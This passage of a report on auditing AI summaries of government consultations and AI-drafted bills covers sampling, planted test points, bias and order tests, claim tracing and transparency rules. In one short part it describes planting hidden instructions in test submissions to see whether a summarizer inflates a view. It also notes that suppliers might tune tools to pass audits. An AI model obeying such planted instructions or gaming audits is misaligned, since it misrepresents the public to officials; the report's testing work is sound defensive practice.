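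Human checks can become much rarer once a tool is in routine use. The UK Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarize asylum interviews, and specialists checked 0.3% of these summaries between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it drew on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

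Unlike consultation summaries, each of these covers one person's interview and goes to the caseworker deciding that person's claim. The 0.3% counts only the summaries specialists checked, and caseworkers may notice some errors themselves. In the Home Office's earlier pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and Open Rights Group reports that later spot checks found a higher rate. At a 9% error rate, 10,000 summaries would include 900 faulty ones, and specialists who checked 30 summaries would find about three of them. Checks on that scale can help estimate how often the tool fails, but they leave nearly all the faulty summaries in use.

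The Home Office also doesn't tell applicants when it has used AI to summarize their interviews. Applicants could probably spot a missing fact faster than any specialist, but they have no reason to ask for the summary. Someone who responds to a consultation is in a similar position if the department never shows them which themes it assigned to their response.

### What the public asks of human oversight

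Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 discussion sessions with 144 people who broadly reflected the UK public. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran the sessions in 2025 with the team that built Consult. Participants learned how Consult works, discussed its benefits and risks, and then chose up to three safeguards that mattered most to them. Eighty-five percent chose human oversight, and more than half chose clear records or guidelines for using AI.

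Participants wanted the amount of checking to vary between consultations. They suggested that people should check a larger share of responses on sensitive or local issues, and one said the sample should depend on "the weightiness of the decision". The Home Office's 0.3% sample would be hard to reconcile with that principle, because few decisions matter more to a person than one on an asylum claim.

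Although 60% of participants felt positive about using Consult, only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk. After hearing how the developers planned to prevent people from manipulating the model, more than three-quarters were still concerned about it. Some were surprised that not all the safeguards were mandatory.

In 2023, before it built CAT, the Department for Transport held interviews and workshops on using AI to analyze consultation responses. Participants were generally comfortable with the idea, partly because humans would still write the government's final response. They worried that AI might misread poor English, but pointed out that human analysts might too. The wider public may be less comfortable. The department also cites a 2024 national survey in which only 30% of adults said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

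Having a person write the final response offers less protection than these participants may have assumed, because someone working only from the themes and counts can't know that the firefighter wrote in.

### Designing a better review

Reviewers can reduce anchoring by reading a random sample of submissions before they see the model's output. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, and saw the model's labels only after choosing their own. The model caught some clues they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker was vegetarian. The study did not test the opposite order, so it shows that the method is practical and lets a model correct people's omissions, but not how much anchoring it prevents.

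Reviewers who form a judgment before seeing the model's are only partly protected from its influence. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from reading submissions, but the result suggests that a department should keep reviewers' original notes so that others can see what they changed after reading the model's version. It also suggests that if a reviewer and a model both overlook a point, their agreement will discourage the reviewer from looking again.

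CAT's reviewers already read a random sample, but they see the tool's themes as they read. Reading the sample before seeing the themes would take little extra work, and software could enforce this order. *Borrowed or kept?* introduces a writing tool that hides its AI panel until the user has submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. A consultation tool could similarly hide its themes until the reviewer has listed the points in the sample.

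Independent double coding, in which two people assign themes without seeing each other's work, shows how much of the disagreement with a model is ordinary disagreement between people. This works only if neither person sees the model's answers, and in the disability benefits evaluation both reviewers saw them. Working without the model takes longer, so a department would probably do it only for a sample.

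If each claim in a summary linked to its sources, a reviewer could check "respondents favored a phased introduction" and find that no submission supports it. Links also work for draft laws if each clause links to a paragraph of the instructions and the drafter has to explain any clause without one. But links can't reveal an omission, because a summary that leaves out a firefighter's submission has no sentence about it to link from.

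There is little evidence that links help reviewers find errors. CAT's users liked tracing themes back through earlier versions, but the department did not test whether this helped them find more errors. Vicente and Matute cite a review of many experiments, which found that showing people a model's explanations made no significant difference to how well they performed with it. Links to respondents' own words may help more than explanations, since the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's account.

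Reviewers also need time, although the evidence is indirect. In the disability benefits evaluation, they changed an average of 0.72 themes in checks that took over a minute and 0.40 in checks that took under five seconds. Longer responses gave them more to change, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. CAT's users often wanted to discuss a theme with a colleague, which sometimes took a while. A department that plans for a quick review because the model has already done most of the analysis may leave no time for these discussions.

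An official would probably find more omissions by reading 100 submissions than by rereading the summary. At the pace of CAT's reviewers, that would take an afternoon.

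## How to audit policy-support AI

Suppose the plan to lower the speed limit on residential streets draws 10,000 submissions instead of ten. One language model produces 20 themes, a count for each, and a summary that makes 60 separate claims. The minister decides to go ahead, officials write drafting instructions, and another model drafts the bill. The ministry now wants to know whether the models changed anything along the way. (The case is invented, and so are its results below.)

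No single test can answer that question, so the ministry's auditors combine several.

| Test | What goes in | What the auditors compute | What it mainly finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for submissions | The list of submissions at each step | How many disappear, and where | Omission |
| Reading a sample | Submissions chosen at random | Points in the sample that the summary lacks | Omission, homogenization |
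| Planting points | A copy of the data with known points added | The share of those points that survives each step | Omission, homogenization |
| Changing the author | The same text under different names and jobs | Differences between the summaries | Tilt |
| Shuffling | The same submissions in different orders | How often each point appears | Omission and tilt caused by position |
| Comparing models | The same submissions, given to several models | Where the models disagree | Homogenization |
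| Coverage by group | The submissions and the summary | How close the summary is to each group's views | Omission, tilt |
| Tracing claims | Every claim in the summary | The share that submissions support | Insertion, tilt |
| Linking clauses | The drafting instructions and the bill | Choices that rest on no instruction | Insertion, omission |
| Repeating the draft | The same instructions, many times | Choices that vary between drafts | Insertion |

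### Accounting for every submission

Auditors first need a fixed record of the submissions as they arrived, the prompts, the exact model version and settings, and the output of each step, including themes that officials later deleted. Without these records, they could tell that a point is missing but not whether a model or an official removed it.

The auditors then count the submissions. The ministry received 10,000, but the model assigned themes to only 9,640. Software had removed 210 duplicates, 90 blank forms and 60 submissions that a filter classified as off topic. The auditors should read all 60, because the filter may have removed submissions from people who reject the premise of the consultation, such as the resident who wrote that the ministry had already made up its mind.

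Mahajan's audit of Canada's AI consultation filtered out off-topic responses. The filter automatically dropped responses that had very little in common with the consultation questions and sent borderline ones to GPT-4o-mini. Under the model's prompt, opposition to AI counted as on topic if the response engaged with the question. Two reviewers labeled 200 responses by hand to set the cutoffs. A government's filter needs at least as much care, since nobody who works with the remaining responses will see what it removed.

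### Reading a random sample

If a share p of the submissions contains a view, the chance that n randomly chosen submissions all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the view at least once, the auditors need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column of the table assumes the average pace of CAT's reviewers, 160 minutes per 100 responses.

| Share holding the view | People among 10,000 | Submissions to read | Reading time |
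|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 1.6 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 80 hours |

The formula slightly overstates how many submissions auditors need to read when the sample is a large share of the total. To find a view held by ten people among 10,000, reading about 2,590 submissions would be enough. For a view held by only one person, the auditors would have to read 9,500. If they read 299, they have a 3% chance of reading the volunteer firefighter's submission.

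The auditors read 299 submissions and write down every point before they open the summary, then check whether the summary includes each one. This catches omission. It also catches homogenization, because the auditors can see that "longer journeys" stands for two different problems. They learn little about how common a missing point is, because a point that appears once in the sample could have been made by one person or by more than 150.

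Auditors also overlook points when they read responses. If they recognize a point only three times out of four, the sample needed to find a view held by 1% of respondents rises from 299 to 398 responses.

Auditors can make better use of their time by sampling particular groups separately. Suppose 300 submissions come from villages without a full-time fire station, and 30 of those mention volunteers who drive their own cars. A sample of 299 from the whole consultation has a 59% chance of including at least one of the 30, while a sample of 29 from the villages has a 95% chance. But the auditors have to guess in advance which groups might have something distinctive to say, and they can't sample the villages separately if the consultation form doesn't ask where people live.

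### The transport department's calculator

The Department for Transport gives CAT's users a calculator for deciding how many responses to read. To build it, the department simulated 200,000 reviews of imaginary consultations, varying the number of responses, the number of themes and how the themes were spread. It then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a review would find at least 95% of the themes.

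The department's example has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each raised in at least 5% of responses. The calculator recommends starting with 120. That is about twice the 59 in the table above, mainly because the reviewer has to see all 15 themes and not just one. If each theme appears in exactly 5% of responses, independently of the others, the chance of seeing them all is

(1 − 0.95ⁿ)¹⁵

which reaches 95% at n = 111. The department's figure is therefore about right for its purpose.

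Savanta, a market research company, suggested the 5% minimum, and the department notes that the results are sensitive to it. With a minimum of 1%, the same calculation gives 566 responses. Someone who reads 120 responses has only an 11% chance of seeing a view held by one person in a thousand, so the calculator offers little assurance that a reader will see the rare points that CAT calls golden insights.

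The department tells users to treat the number as a starting point and to continue if they keep finding themes that CAT missed. For consultations with fewer than 50 responses, it had them read every response. The ministry could consider reading all 10,000. At the pace of CAT's reviewers, this would take one person about 270 hours, or seven weeks, which may be reasonable for a law that affects every driver in the country.

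### Planting known points

Auditors can test how a tool handles rare points by planting submissions that make them, instead of searching the data for real examples. They copy the data, add submissions whose content they know, and run the whole process on the copy, which keeps the test out of the real results.

In the example, road safety officers, bus drivers and disability groups write 40 points that a minister ought to hear, and the auditors insert each point into one to ten submissions. They also insert 20 trivial points, such as a preference for green signs, because a good summary should leave those out. They then track the 40 useful points through the process.

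| Step | Useful points still present, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Model's first list of topics | 36 |
| List after the model merges similar topics | 27 |
| List after officials approve it | 25 |
| Written summary | 14 |

The largest losses happen when the model merges topics and when it writes the summary. The ministry could show officials the long list and ask the model for a separate section on rare points. Changing the first step would achieve little. The percentages are rough, since 27 out of 40 is compatible with a true survival rate of about 52% to 80%.

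The planted text has to resemble what people really write, or the test will be too easy. One way is to take real submissions from an old consultation and add a sentence to each, without correcting the original spelling. The test submissions should include some difficult cases, such as sarcasm, a condition attached to support, or an important fact at the end of a long complaint about something else.

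Auditors can test whether a model inserts claims by removing the submissions that could support them. If a summary includes the claim that respondents favored a phased introduction, the auditors can delete every submission that mentions phasing and run the tool several more times. If the claim keeps appearing, the model is supplying it.

A few planted submissions should also contain hidden instructions, such as a line telling the model to describe the writer's view as widely held. The auditors then compare the summary with one made without those submissions. The Department for Transport lists such exercises in its ongoing safety work on CAT, but its evaluation gives no results for them.

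Planting can only cover points that the auditors and their helpers think of. This is a weakness because a large part of a consultation's purpose is to bring in points that would surprise them.

### Changing the author and the order

To check whether the tool treats people equally, the auditors can adapt the experiment in which Kim and colleagues attributed the same comments to street vendors and financial analysts. They remove all identifying details from 50 submissions, then add to each an opening sentence of the form "My name is ..., and I am a ..." and a matching signature. They do this for eight invented authors and run the tool twice on each version, which produces 800 summaries.

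Removing the original details takes more work than it seems. Kim and colleagues planned to check 10% to 15% of the automatic deletions by hand, but the deletions needed so much correction that people reviewed every comment.

Auditors also need to know how much summaries vary when the input stays the same. Kim and colleagues had the models summarize 20 comments five times each and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeated runs differ much less than the comments do. They set a minimum of 0.70. Similarity to the original comment passed at 0.88, but sentiment fell just short at 0.695. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached only 0.656 on similarity. A ministry using a model like that would need more repeated runs before attributing a difference between summaries to the commenter's job.

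Auditors should delete the inserted names and jobs from the summaries before scoring them. They should then read the pairs with the biggest differences instead of relying on the average.

This test detects bias caused by who the writer seems to be. Because the text stays the same, the test can't show whether the tool does worse on how certain people write. To check that, the auditors need text that people from different groups wrote in their own words, labeled by someone who hasn't seen the tool's answers.

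Auditors can shuffle the submissions to test whether their order affects the summary. They run the tool ten times with the submissions in their original order and ten times in random orders, then count how often each point appears. Suppose a firefighter's point appears in all ten runs with the original order but in only four of the shuffled ones. Its original position probably affects whether it reaches the minister. If it appears about half the time in both sets, the cause is ordinary variation between runs. Shuffling won't expose a point that the model drops every time, because it will be missing in any order.

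Where a summary names its contributors, as many do for organizations, auditors can also have a second model rebuild each contributor's position from the summary alone, then compare it with the original. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) checked whether the choice of second model matters by having four models rebuild 147 speeches from the European Parliament. The resulting scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.86, so the general pattern held, although an individual speaker's score could change with the model.

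### Using disagreement to decide what to read

The auditors next give the submissions and the approved list of themes to four models from different companies to find out which submissions are hard to classify, so that people can read those first.

Najera and colleagues had four models classify rulemaking comments using a fixed list of themes. In about 21% of cases, the models either chose at least three different themes or disagreed about the writer's position. At that rate, the ministry would have about 2,100 such submissions. The auditors could start with those where the models disagree about whether the writer supports the plan, then read a random sample of the rest.

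Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's label, along with the model's name, instead of combining the labels into one answer. CAT combines them, assigning a theme only if most of its model runs agree. The Department for Transport found that voting improved accuracy, especially for ranking themes, but a reader of the final result can't tell a unanimous decision from a narrow one. The department suggests a future version could use disagreement to flag responses for an expert, which would keep the benefits of both approaches.

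Agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because models learn from much of the same text and four of them can miss the same unusual argument. The auditors should also read 59 submissions on which all the models agree. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among such submissions is below 5%.

### Measuring coverage by group

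To compare groups, the auditors calculate each submission's coverage, as in the Canadian audit, and average the scores by group. They can use groups that respondents declare, such as drivers and cyclists, and groups that software forms from similar texts. They then read the 20 worst-covered submissions in each of the lowest-scoring groups and decide whether the summary omitted the argument or worded it differently. A human-written summary of the same length is a fairer baseline than randomly chosen responses.

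Mahajan has released an open-source tool for this, the Co-creation Provenance Lab. An official uploads the responses and the summary, sees which groups have low coverage, edits the summary and watches the scores change. It can also create a page where individual respondents check whether the summary represents them.

Both features need care because their results can depend on the embedding model. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, between 9% and 14% of people switched between included and excluded. In a consultation of 10,000 people, a page telling respondents whether they were included could therefore give around a thousand of them a different answer depending on the model used. The ranking of groups was more stable.

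Editing a summary to raise its scores is also risky. Adding the sentence "Some respondents mentioned speed bumps, crossings and emergency services" would probably raise the summary's scores for several neglected groups without reporting what any of them wanted. The scores are more useful for choosing what to read than as a target.

### Tracing every claim

For each of the summary's 60 claims, software retrieves the submissions that seem closest to it. An auditor then checks whether those submissions support the claim, whether the claim reverses their position, and whether a word like "most" matches the counts.

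| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 51 |
| Wrong quantity, such as "most" for 38% | 5 |
| Position reversed, or its condition dropped | 2 |
| No support found | 2 |

A person has to make these decisions, because a high similarity score doesn't prove support. Mahajan compared each sentence of the Canadian summaries with the ten closest responses. A sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation had an average similarity of 0.69, but GPT-4o-mini classified it as inferred from the responses. It classified a sentence about ethical guidelines as directly supported, although the similarity was 0.53.

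"No support found" is also only as reliable as the search behind it. The auditors can measure that reliability by using the same search to look for the points they planted earlier. If it finds 38 of the 40, they have good reason to believe that nobody asked for a phased introduction.

Tracing the summary's claims back to the submissions can't reveal omissions, so the auditors also check whether each point in their random sample appears in the summary. The first check measures precision and the second measures recall.

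### Linking the bill to its instructions

The same method works on the draft law. Suppose the drafting instructions contain five points:

1. Set a limit of 30 kilometers an hour on residential streets.
2. Exempt emergency vehicles that are answering a call.
3. Let councils exempt bus routes.
4. Fine drivers who break the limit.
5. Review the effects after two years.

The auditors go through the bill and match each choice in it to an instruction.

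| Clause in the bill | Instruction | Choice with no instruction behind it | Question for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A residential street is one where at least half the buildings are homes | 1 | The definition | Should it include a street with a school and few homes? |
| An emergency vehicle is one that an emergency service owns | 2 | Ownership as the test | What about staff or volunteers in their own cars? |
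| A council may exempt a bus route after consulting the bus company | 3 | Only the company has a say | Should residents have one too? |
| The fine is 100 euros and doubles after 28 days | 4 | The amount and the doubling | Do you want either? |
| The law starts on January 1 | None | The date | Will the signs be ready? |
| No clause | 5 | None | Did you drop the review on purpose? |

The auditors have to link each drafting choice to an instruction, not just each clause. The second clause is clearly based on an instruction, but the word "owns" isn't, and that word decides whether the firefighter gets a fine. A useful rule is to accept a link only if two competent drafters, working from the instruction alone, would have to make the same choice. Otherwise a vague instruction such as "include suitable penalties" would justify almost anything.

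Every unlinked choice goes back to the ministry, which can approve, change or remove it. Many will be routine. The auditors also check that each instruction appears in the draft, because a model can leave out instructions as well as add to them, as the last row of the table shows.

The auditors can check the table by generating repeated drafts, as in the damp example. They have each of two models write the bill ten times. If the fine varies from 60 to 200 euros, the instructions didn't determine the amount.

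Auditors can also vary the apparent source of the instructions. They can keep the instructions the same but add a note attributing them to a drivers' association for one set of drafts and to a cycling charity for the other. The bills should be the same, so a consistent difference in the fines or exemptions would be bias.

These tests can't find a problem that arose before the instructions, such as a consultation summary that omitted the volunteers. The auditors should follow a few of the planted points from the submissions through the options paper to the instructions, and record where each one disappears.

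### What the scores can't settle

Similarity scores are poor at detecting reversed positions, as Cunningham and colleagues showed with an invented debate about office snacks. Any test that relies on similarity can only help auditors choose which texts a person should read.

Using a language model as the judge saves time but adds the judge's own errors. The Department for Transport tested its judge on themes that people had matched by hand, and it reached an F1 score of 0.8. The department found that simple yes-or-no questions worked best, and it averaged results over five runs. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. If the judge and the summarizer both treat a care worker's unpaid travel and a bus company's timetable as the same complaint, the audit will record the merge as correct.

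Auditors can limit this by using a judge from a different company and checking a few hundred of its decisions by hand. They should report its error rate separately for each form of hidden value injection, since a judge that is good at spotting insertions may be bad at spotting lost conditions. A finer scale than a plain match score can also help. The department describes a method by Player and colleagues in which two researchers classify each pair of human and model themes as in agreement, complementary, dissonant or silent. This separates themes that conflict ("dissonant") from themes that are absent ("silent"), which a plain match score would count as the same failure.

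A large audit will also produce false alarms. If auditors make 40 comparisons and count any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as a finding, they should expect about two findings even from a perfect tool. Kim and colleagues used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, and registered their plan before collecting the data. A ministry could likewise publish its list of tests in advance.

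Nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Kim and colleagues leave open how much unequal treatment an agency should accept. A single overall score would be a bad answer, because 58 accurate claims could then make up for two invented ones. It makes more sense to set a separate rule for each kind of problem. The ministry could decide, for example, that:

- officials correct every reversed position and unsupported claim, however few there are
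- every unlinked choice in the bill goes back to the ministry
- if fewer than nine in ten of the useful planted points reach officials, they work from a longer list of themes
- the department explains in public any gap between groups that is larger than the variation between runs.

What counts as an acceptable score depends partly on how well people do the same task. If a human team summarizing the same copy of the data kept only 10 of the 40 planted points, the model's 14 would look better, although the minister would still be missing most of them. The ministry could run this comparison on a few hundred submissions.

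### Who should run the audit

The teams that built Consult and CAT also carried out the main published evaluations of them. These teams know the tools best and can fix the faults they find, but they have an interest in good results. The officials responsible for the policy would be worse auditors, since they may not mind if the tool omits an inconvenient argument.

For an ordinary consultation, analysts from elsewhere in the department could run most of these tests in a week or two, and most of the cost would be their reading time. For a consultation as large as the UK's on children and social media, an outside body such as a national audit office or a university should choose the samples and write the planted points. The draft bill is harder to share because it is confidential, but the drafting office could keep the table of clauses itself and release it when the government introduces the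 bill.

A new model or prompt can also make an audit out of date. The Department for Transport keeps an automated set of tests that it can run after each change to CAT. Such tests are a low-effort safeguard for any department that rents a model from a supplier. The planted points should be new each time, or developers may tune the tool to pass.

Respondents could also act as auditors. If the ministry sent each of them the themes it had assigned to their submission, the firefighter could report a mistake in a minute. Consult doesn't offer this. In its transparency record for the tool, DSIT states that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to individual departments. But an omission can do harm before anyone makes a decision. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, Beth Noveck argues that the people an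 AI summary represents should be able to contest it, and that officials should be able to trace it back to the evidence.

### What governments have to publish

No official guidance seems to set out an audit like this one. The CAT evaluation comes closest, but it describes one department's practice. Najera and colleagues cite lessons from a pilot on public comments, published by the US health department in 2024, and those lessons center on human review. The EU's AI Act emphasizes transparency, but according to Mahajan, it doesn't require anyone to check whether a consultation summary represents the people who responded.

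Britain does require a public record of the tools themselves. The government announced the requirement for all central departments in February 2024 and intends to extend it to the wider public sector, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Departments may withhold information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game a process. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the government had published 26 records from central departments and their agencies over the previous few months, plus 10 from devolved and local government. When the evaluation of CAT came out, in December 2025 according to Computer Weekly, the Department for Transport had drafted a record for the tool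 but not yet published it.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. In the record for Consult, the first tier contains little more than a name, a short description and a link. The second covers the owner, model, tests and risks, and includes a fairly frank account of where people did better than the tool.

DSIT's record of Consult is of limited use to an auditor. DSIT published it in May 2025, three months after Consult's first live test, yet it describes the tool as "pre-deployment" with a few test users. It names GPT-4o as the model, but under "model version" it gives the API version, which doesn't identify the release of GPT-4o used. It also describes the tool only in general, so someone who answered the consultation on children and social media can't learn from it which model and prompts processed their response.

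For each consultation, a department should therefore also publish:

- the exact model versions, settings and prompts, including any standing instructions from the supplier that it has been able to obtain
- the number of submissions at every step, with reasons for each removal
- the model's original themes and the final ones, showing what officials merged or deleted
- the results of the audit, including tests that the tool failed
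- the submissions themselves, without personal details.

The submissions are the most important material to release, because outsiders who have them can repeat nearly every test on the summary. Publishing them carries a privacy risk even with names deleted, since people in a small village could still identify a volunteer firefighter who wrote in. A department could give approved researchers access to the sensitive submissions and publish the rest. It should release the prompts only after the consultation closes, so that campaigns can't tailor submissions to them.

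### What to put in the contract

A department that rents its model can run many of these tests only if the supplier cooperates, so it needs to secure that cooperation before it buys. Existing approval processes don't settle this. FedRAMP certification covers security but not fairness, so Kim and colleagues suggest adding tests like theirs to the US purchasing process. The GSA's new contract clause lets the government test models for bias but doesn't specify a test for summaries.

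For the speed limit consultation, the ministry would want the right to run its own tests on the system it will use, including the supplier's hidden instructions, because testing the model alone may give different results. It would also want the supplier to keep the same model version available until the analysis is finished and to give notice before any change. If the model changes halfway through 10,000 submissions, tests of one version won't show how the other handled its half.
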